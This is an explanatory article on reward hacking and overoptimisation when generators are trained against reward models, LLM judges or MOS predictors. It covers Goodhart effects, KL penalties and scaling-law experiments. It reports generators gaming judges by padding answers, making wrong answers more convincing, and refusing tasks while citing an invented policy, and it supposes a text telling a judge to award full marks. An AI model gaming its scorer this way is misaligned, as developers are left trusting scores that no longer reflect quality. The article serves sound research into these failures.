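# Training a generator against a model that scores it: how the score can rise without the quality

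## Generators, critics and the gap between score and quality

Developers of text and speech systems often improve one model by training it to raise the scores that a second model gives its output. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this with small language models and an automatic judge that scored each answer from 0 to 9. They had trained the judge to imitate a larger model's grading. Late in training, most of the small models were earning the full 9 from the judge, but their scores from the larger model had begun to fall.

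The generator is the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A critic is any model whose scores are used to train the generator or select among its outputs, and a judge is a critic that is a language model and reads and grades text. The training score, often called the proxy reward, is the score that training pushes up. A reference evaluator measures quality but plays no part in training the generator.

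### Why developers use automatic critics

Training requires judgements faster than people can supply them. The runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) were small by industry standards, yet each produced 76,800 answers to grade (300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a serious collection of human preferences costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Many new projects use feedback from an AI model instead of human data.

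Human ratings are no cheaper to collect for speech. The usual measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. *SpeechQualityLLM* (2025) attributes the expense to the controlled listening conditions, calibrated playback equipment and trained subjects that the standard tests require. *ProxyMOS* (2026) needed 11,500 ratings of quality and another 28,000 of intonation for a single Russian test set of 4,600 utterances, counting only ratings that passed a reliability filter.

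Many tasks also have no correct answer to check against. A program can score a sum against an answer key and code against tests, but it has nothing similar for comparing poems. Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A person or a critic has to judge which is better.

### Kinds of critic

Two largely separate research communities build critics, one making reward models for training and the other making metrics for evaluating finished systems. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that both kinds of critic do the same job of scoring the quality of generated content, and finds that citations between the two fields make up less than a tenth of the total.

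A scalar reward model is a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Its training data are pairs of outputs in which a person, or another model, has marked one as better. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability that the first output wins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

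A prompted judge needs no special training. Its operator gives a general language model the task, the output and grading instructions, and asks for a mark or for the better of two outputs. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their judges, and they used the average of all ten possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of the single most likely mark. This gives a finer signal than whole numbers. Comparing outputs in pairs took them roughly six times as much training time as marking them one by one.

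A rubric judge marks each item on a list of weighted criteria as met or unmet, instead of giving one overall verdict. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. The criteria can be specific to one prompt. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide for each item, but the judge can still mark an item wrongly.

MOS predictors are the speech equivalent of reward models. *From Evaluation to Optimization* (2025) traces their development. Early networks learned to reproduce the output of older formulas such as PESQ, which compares a processed recording with its clean original. Later ones learned directly from listeners' ratings and need no clean original. DNSMOS, for example, was trained on noisy clips that people had rated for signal quality, background noise and overall quality. UTMOS and NISQA are other widely used examples.

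The last kind is the discriminator, known from generative adversarial networks. It learns to distinguish the generator's output from real human text or recordings, and its estimate of how likely a sample is to be real becomes the score. Because this score measures resemblance to human work, a dull, typical sentence can score very well. Developers usually train a discriminator in alternation with the generator but mostly leave the other critics frozen.

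### Ways of raising the score

The mildest method is filtering, also called rejection sampling. The generator writes several outputs per prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful cases, according to Lambert), the critic scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n skips the fine-tuning and delivers the highest-scoring of n outputs.

Preference training works from pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer collects outputs $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (rejected), often with a strong language model choosing the winner, and trains the generator $\pi$ to minimise

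$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula ties the new model to the old one. The loss falls as the gap between winner and loser widens. Lambert notes that the probability of both outputs often drops, the loser's further than the winner's. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and it goes to outputs outside the pair, which the critic may never have scored.

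Reinforcement learning brings the critic into the loop. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator writes a group of outputs for one prompt, the critic scores each, and the algorithm converts score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The updated generator then produces a new group of outputs, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

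Direct gradient ascent avoids trial and error. A neural critic is differentiable, so one can compute how a tiny change in any part of the input would affect its score. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, took speech already cleaned by an enhancement system, added a faint signal to the waveform, and adjusted that signal over 500 steps to raise the average score of four MOS predictors. A second term in their objective penalised distance from the original recording. Others include a predictor's score in the speech system's training loss, so that the gradient changes the system's weights. This is harder with text, because words are discrete and a gradient does not pass directly through the choice of a word.

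Filtering, best-of-n and GRPO need only scores from the critic, and DPO needs only a ranking of two outputs, so all four work with a critic that is accessible only through a company's interface. Gradient ascent needs access to the critic's internals, and Ochiai and colleagues had to rewrite parts of each predictor before they could compute gradients through it.

They also differ in pressure, meaning how far they can carry the output from where it began. The usual gauge is the KL divergence between the trained generator and its starting point:

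$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average increase in log probability, since the start of training, of outputs sampled from the trained generator. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the generator now favours outputs that were once very rare. Because best-of-n draws n times, it can make any given output at most n times as likely, so its divergence cannot exceed $\log n$, about 2.8 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Lambert reports that in practice it produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the training score to limit the divergence, although Liu and colleagues left this penalty out of their main runs after finding no benefit from it.

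Reinforcement learning can reinforce a high-scoring output only after the generator has produced it. In one check in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the generator was trained against a judge with a planted flaw. Only 5 of its 76,800 answers were of the kind that would have exploited the flaw, and it never learned the exploit. Gradient ascent doesn't have to find such an output by chance, because the critic's derivatives give the direction that raises the score.

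### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the Bank of England published work in which Charles Goodhart, then one of its economists, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding to argue that it could drop direct controls on bank credit and rely on interest rates alone. It dropped the controls in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation for broad money, its preferred measure, had failed.

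Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the failure to the change of regime itself, in which banks freed from controls competed for deposits with higher interest rates and so swelled the measured money stock. The equation for narrow money kept working. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries at the time, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, writing that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper in a bibliography as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

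The version most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both wordings are too strong when applied to critics, because training against an imperfect critic often improves the output for a while. The practical problem is knowing when the improvement has stopped.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and constant bias

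Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking as a shift of the generator towards outputs that maximise the training score while the quality developers actually want gets worse. A slightly wider definition fits the experiments better. It counts any rise in the training score that comes from exploiting the critic's errors instead of improving the output, whether quality falls or stays the same. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained generators on school mathematics problems against frozen judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of 12 settings. The narrower definition would exclude any setting where accuracy held steady.

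In overoptimisation, quality rises with the training score at first, levels off, and then falls while the score continues to climb. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised generator may also score very well on new prompts, because the fault lies in what the score measures.

A critic misdirects training when its errors vary between the outputs being compared, so one that is equally generous to all of them causes neither problem. Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt 5, 5, 6 and 8. GRPO subtracts the mean of 6 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. A judge that gives every answer one more mark produces scores of 6, 6, 7 and 9, and the advantages are identical. Best-of-n also picks the same winner, the Bradley–Terry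 difference is unchanged, and the added constant has no gradient. But if the judge adds four marks to one of the weakest answers because it is long, the original scores become 9, 5, 6 and 8, and training reinforces the padded answer most.

Filtering is a partial exception. Leniency towards one prompt cancels out if the developer keeps the best output for each prompt. But if the developer keeps the highest scores across all prompts, or everything above a fixed mark, outputs for the leniently scored prompts displace the rest. Leniency also makes the score unreliable as an absolute grade. For this reason, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* counts exploitation as a rise, from the first step, in the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Those it accepted before training began are the judge's errors, and they become evidence of hacking only when the generator produces more of them.

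### Four stand-ins for quality

All of these definitions refer to $r^*$, which nobody observes. Experimenters use a reference evaluator instead, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that evaluator. Four kinds of evaluator are common, and each can be wrong in a different way.

- A stronger judge can have exploitable errors of its own. In another part of the experiment by Liu and colleagues, generators earned high marks from the larger model by refusing the task and citing an invented policy against it.
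- An answer key usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a correct result at the end of invalid reasoning counts in full.
- Human listeners are noisy and panels are small. Ochiai and colleagues had eleven usable listeners, who preferred, of two competing systems, the one that a competition's own listening test had ranked lower, on different recordings and with a different rating method.
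- A panel of other metrics may share training data, and therefore errors, with the critic under test, and its members can fail on unfamiliar material. In *ProxyMOS*, one predictor's rank correlation with listeners was 0.77 on enhanced natural speech and 0.47 on synthetic Russian.

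## Theory: why a rising score can come with falling quality

A critic's score is the sum of what the output deserves and what the critic gets wrong:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The first term is true quality. The second, $b$, is systematic bias, an error that the critic repeats whenever it scores the same output. The last, $\varepsilon$, is noise that varies between scorings and averages zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language-model judges. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in average bias without a rise in average quality. The biases studied in the paper include bonuses for particular words and for self-praise.

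### What selection does to each part

Choosing outputs by their total score favours high values of all three terms, and most of all the term that varies most. Take noise first. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point, and that the critic has no bias. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs will then score about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that is quality. A perfect critic would have found an output 1.77 points better than average, and the noisy one finds an output 1.25 points better. In general, the expected quality of an output with score $m$ is

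$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma_q^2$ the variance of quality and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise. The fraction is always positive, so noise wastes some of the selection but never reverses it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Noise matters even less in reinforcement learning, because the generator writes many similar outputs and the errors on them average out.

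Bias doesn't average out. A phrase that earns undeserved marks once earns them every time, and each update makes it more common. Even so, a biased critic can be useful. If score and quality are jointly normal, expected quality changes with the score at a rate of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r^*, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r^*) + \operatorname{Cov}(r^*, b)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

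which is negative only if the bias works strongly against quality. It is also constant, so in this model quality either rises throughout or falls throughout. Overoptimisation, where quality rises and then falls, needs a bend in the relationship: a range of high scores in which a better score goes with a worse output. For best-of-n this is exact. Drawing more outputs always moves probability towards higher scores, so mean quality cannot fall unless such a range exists.

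### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. The first, regressional Goodhart, is the noise effect just described. A company that synthesises 16 versions of a sentence and publishes the one with the highest predicted MOS will usually publish a good recording, but one that is worse than predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. That correction is of limited use here, because if every score is equally noisy, shrinking them all towards the average makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't change which output ranks highest.

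Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The critic may have learned a simplified rule that was nearly right for its training data, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. In ordinary recordings, less background noise means better sound, and a MOS predictor can learn that rule from them. A noise suppressor trained against the predictor might then remove quiet consonants along with the hiss. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply and the change can't be seen in typical outputs.

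In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimizing against that model then produces longer answers that are no more informative. A cruder version changes only the measure, as when a teacher alters the grades. Ochiai and colleagues showed this in audio by adding a faint signal to speech recordings, which raised the predicted MOS without improving the sound.

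Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. A contractor paid for every document that passes an automatic judge might insert a sentence telling the judge to award full marks. Whether a generator in training counts as such an agent is partly a matter of definition. Training gives it an incentive, but it doesn't need to understand the critic. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on the critic's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

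The categories overlap. Padding an answer is a causal effect if length never improved answers, and an extremal one if longer answers were better up to a point. The distinction still matters in practice because making the critic more accurate on typical outputs reduces the regressional effect but may do nothing about the extremal or adversarial ones.

### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A generator can produce three outputs, here labelled A, B and C.

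| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The critic's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which is weak in A (0.2) and B (0.3) and at its maximum in C. The score is therefore too low by 0.28 for A and 0.12 for B, and too high by 0.24 for C.

This critic is good on the starting generator's outputs. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and it ranks two different, randomly drawn outputs correctly 92% of the time. But it gives its highest score to the worst output, C. Gans shows that a generator trained on this score with a vanishing KL penalty ends up producing only C, and mean quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

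Gans does not carry the example over to best-of-n. The following extension is a fresh calculation from the same numbers. The critic ranks B lowest, then A, then C, so best-of-n returns B only if all n draws are B, and returns C if even one draw is C:

$$P(B) = 0.49^n, \qquad P(C) = 1 - 0.98^n, \qquad P(A) = 0.98^n - 0.49^n$$

| n | Probability of C | Mean critic score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
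| 1 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

Quality peaks at n = 4. The first few draws improve quality by nearly eliminating B, and further draws mostly raise the chance of finding C. From n = 19 onwards, the selected output is worse on average than a single random draw. Between n = 16 and n = 64, the score rises by 0.009 while quality drops by 0.22, so the score alone would not reveal the decline.

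Quality rises before it falls because the critic's worst error is on a rare output. Wahi compares two flawed critics on a set of five outputs with a starting quality of 0.31. One critic overrates the two rarest outputs, and quality under best-of-n rises to 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The other overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and quality falls from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible courses for quality as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem that best-of-n allows at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality is too strong. A counterexample has four outputs with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001, in rising order of score, and qualities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 1. Mean quality is 0.69 at n = 1, 0.85 at n = 5, 0.24 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000,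 so it has two turning points. The theorem holds when average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. A developer who tunes n by looking for a single peak is relying on that condition.

### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough

Developers usually test a critic on outputs from existing generators. In Gans's example, a random test set of 50 outputs has a 36% chance of containing no C, and a typical one contains a single C, which barely affects the average. After best-of-64 selection, C makes up 73% of the outputs and A nearly all the rest. The critic gets every comparison between A and C wrong, so its accuracy on pairs of different outputs falls from 92% to practically zero, even though its scores are unchanged.

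A neural critic also misjudges some outputs unlike those in its training data, scoring some too low and others too high, because its training constrains its scores only on the examples it was given. Overrating does more harm than underrating, because the generator's training reinforces overrated outputs and discards underrated ones. The generator therefore moves towards unfamiliar outputs that the critic happens to overrate.

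Pairwise training data allow even more error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry method records which output won but not by how much. The paper argues that a reward model can reach the lowest possible training loss while its error against true quality grows without limit.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a critic hackable if there is any pair of generators for which the critic's average score is higher for one but true quality is higher for the other. This standard is so strict that few useful critics could meet it, and the paper concludes that learned rewards are better treated as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. However, the definition covers every conceivable pair, including generators that no training run would reach. Gans's critic is hackable by this definition,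 but best-of-4 with it still improves quality by 0.10.

### The pass rate of an accept-or-reject judge

Many judges give only a verdict of right or wrong, and for these the relationship between score and quality is simple accounting. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The pass rate $p$ is

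$$p = a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, subtracts accuracy from both sides to get the amount by which the judge overstates performance:

$$p - a = (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because FPR cannot exceed 1 and the subtracted term cannot be negative. The score can overstate a generator's performance by up to 80 percentage points if the generator is right 20% of the time, but by at most 10 if it is right 90% of the time.

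Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The weaker generator, which is right 20% of the time, passes 43% of the time. If training makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 90% of them, its pass rate rises to 91% while its accuracy stays at 20%. The same change raises the pass rate of the stronger generator, which is right 90% of the time, only from 88.5% to 94.5%. The weaker generator's pass rate rises more because most of its answers are wrong. In Zhou's experiments, the gap came close to the ceiling for generators with low accuracy.

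The effect on filtered data is just as uneven. The share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 44% to 21% for the weak generator and from 97% to 90% for the strong one.

The bound is a ceiling and not a forecast, because it rests only on the fact that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhou also uses a version based on accuracy before training. That version assumes that training doesn't change accuracy, so it can fail if accuracy falls, because the pass rate can then overstate it by more. To predict which setups are most exposed, Zhou multiplies the judge's initial false-positive rate by the generator's error rate.

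"Strong" here means accurate on the task at hand. A capable generator facing very hard problems has a low $a$ and is just as exposed as a weak generator on easy ones. Even when the ceiling is small, a developer who sees the pass rate rise from 88.5% to 94.5% could easily mistake this for progress, though the generator answers no more questions correctly than before.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

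The KL penalty is the most common protection against these effects. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the reasoning: if the critic learned from the starting generator's outputs, a generator that stays close to them stays where the critic is accurate. The cost is that it also learns less. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the generator that maximises the penalised score is

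$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\lambda}\, e^{b(x,y)/\lambda}$$

ignoring noise. Each output's starting probability is multiplied by one factor for its quality and another for the critic's bias, and a smaller $\lambda$ magnifies both. Applied to Gans's three outputs, the formula gives these figures:

| Penalty weight λ | Mean critic score | Mean quality | Mean quality with a perfect critic |
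|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The penalty works well at around 0.03. A stronger one keeps the generator close to its mediocre starting point, and a weaker one lets it find C. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma in general terms: a strong penalty gives near-optimal results only if the starting generator or the critic is already good enough. Finding the best setting requires measuring quality independently, because the critic's scores don't reveal it.

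A penalty does provide one firm guarantee. If the critic's error always lies within a range of width $M$, then, as Wahi shows from a standard inequality, training can change the average overestimate by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

At a divergence of 0.02, the limit is a tenth of the error's range. At a divergence of 2, it equals the full range $M$ and gives no information, since the error could never change by more than that. Best-of-16 can already come close to a divergence of 2, so the guarantee is useful only for very light optimisation.

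The penalty also limits how much the generator changes but not in which direction, and it takes no account of which answers are correct, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes. A small move in a bad direction can therefore be worse than a large one elsewhere. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely, equally worthless outputs, where the critic gives the second a full mark. Raising the first output's probability to 0.7 produces a divergence of 0.28 and reduces the critic's overestimate. Raising the second's from 0.33 to 0.40 produces a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the overestimate. The penalty does not correct the critic's errors, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge".

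#### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the critic sometimes makes enormous errors. The proof assumes that the starting generator's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. Under this assumption, another generator can reach any given average score with a KL divergence from the starting generator arbitrarily close to zero.

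A generator can raise its average score with little divergence by making extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose an ordinary output has a probability of $t^{-3}$ of scoring above $t$. Raising that probability to $1/t$ adds about 1.5 points to the average score, whatever the value of $t$. The divergence is about 0.013 at $t$ = 1,000 and only about 0.00003 at $t$ = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same change produces a divergence of nearly 1 at both values, so the score can't rise much while the divergence stays small. In the heavy-tailed case, all but a tiny fraction of outputs stay as they were. If quality has a light tail, its average barely changes even though the average score rises substantially.

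Quality ends up no better than at the start but not necessarily worse, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for this result. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which applies.

The heavy-tail result does not apply to critics with a fixed scale, such as a judge that marks from 0 to 9 or a MOS predictor that stops at 5, because they have no extreme scores to exploit. Training against them can still fail in other ways, as Gans's example shows with scores that all lie between 0 and 1. Whether an unbounded reward model has a heavy tail has to be tested, and Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly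 normal, which suggests a light tail, though its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35, although a more powerful search might find a worse case.

Light-tailed error is not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, but they assume that the error is independent of quality, that both have light tails, and that quality has no upper limit. Without independence, the result can fail. In one of their counterexamples, a critic's scores are right on average at every level of quality, but they scatter widely for middling outputs and are exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs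 that the critic happens to overrate, and pushing the score further stops improving quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without assuming independence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed quality falling under optimisation, although reward models whose errors are light-tailed and independent of quality should not produce that fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are related to quality, and that the outputs reward models overrate most tend to be bad ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

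#### The loss from a single imperfect critic

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn that relationship into an exact formula. They compare the best generator for a perfect critic, $\pi^*$, with the best generator for an imperfect one, using the same prompt and the same penalty weight. Writing $N = r - r^*$ for the critic's error, one can rearrange their result for the lost quality as

$$\text{loss} = -\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\big(r^*,\, e^{N/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\big[e^{N/\lambda}\big]}$$

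A constant error again causes no loss. The loss is large when the critic scores poor outputs too highly, and the exponential gives the largest overestimates most of the weight. Halving $\lambda$ squares each of these weights.

The weights grow exponentially with the critic's error and with $1/\lambda$, but the loss does not, although the paper describes it that way. The loss can never exceed the difference between the best and worst outputs, and it need not grow steadily as $\lambda$ falls. In Gans's example the loss is 0.06 at $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.04 at 0.03, 0.12 at 0.01 and 0.35 at 0.005, and it levels off at 0.5.

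A second result relates the loss to the critic's accuracy on ordinary outputs. For bounded scores, the loss is at most the critic's root-mean-square error on the starting generator's outputs, multiplied by the standard deviation of true quality and by a constant that depends on $\lambda$. In principle, then, a critic that is accurate enough on ordinary outputs is safe to optimise, but the constant can be very large when $\lambda$ is small. If scores and true quality lie between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is $e^{2/\lambda}/\lambda$, which is about 7 for $\lambda$ = 1 and nearly 5 billion for $\lambda$ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same bound to analyse the averaging of several critics.

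Their formulas describe a generator that has fully optimised the penalised score. They ran no experiments on reward hacking, but they measured how close common methods come to that optimum on summarising posts and giving safe answers. Best-of-n came very close, with n as high as 10,000. DPO, GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, raised the score considerably less for the same divergence, so real training runs may stop well short of that optimum.

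## Text experiments that check the training judge with a stronger judge

To check whether a critic's score still tracks quality, an experimenter can have a stronger judge grade the same outputs. The experimenter trains a generator against the critic, saves copies of the generator during training, and compares the critic's score for each copy's answers with a reference score from the stronger judge. If the critic's score keeps rising after the reference score starts to fall, the generator has probably found something that only the critic rewards.

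Cost is the usual reason for not training against the stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that their stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford to use it every 20 steps but not for every answer. They also explain why the shape of the two judges' score curves matters more than the distance between them. If one judge is always ten points stricter, its whole curve is ten points lower, but strictness alone can't make that curve bend downwards while the training judge's curve rises.

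### The 2022 experiment and its formulas

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as critics. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters against each critic, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others, and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

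They measured the distance from the starting generator as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The gain in the reference score followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Since the KL divergence is the square of $d$, the generator loses all its gains at 4 times the peak's divergence under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

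Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose these formulas by trying various curves and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger critics were safer to optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every critic and $\beta$ shrank as the critic grew, so quality peaked later and higher. Giving the critics more training data also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and had less to gain, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same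 effect on quality as stopping the run early.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting generator than the other method did for the same gain, and it diverged further before it overoptimised. The two methods' results looked much more alike when plotted against the critic's score instead of divergence, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

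One gap in the original results was how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 experiments gave no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a reference reward model of 70 billion parameters and critics of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in reference score was roughly proportional to

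$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that a developer should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the data, and that extra data buys little. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling of this form, assuming that the qualities of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The ceiling applies to any way of using the comparisons. It shows where the gains must stop but, unlike the 2022 formulas, doesn't describe how far quality falls afterwards. The experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights the generator's answers by their scores, so they don't show whether the same formula fits reinforcement learning.

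### Training with a weak judge and with a strong one

The critics in both of these studies were reward models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the same design with language models that grade answers against rubrics. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter generator separately on medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. In each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

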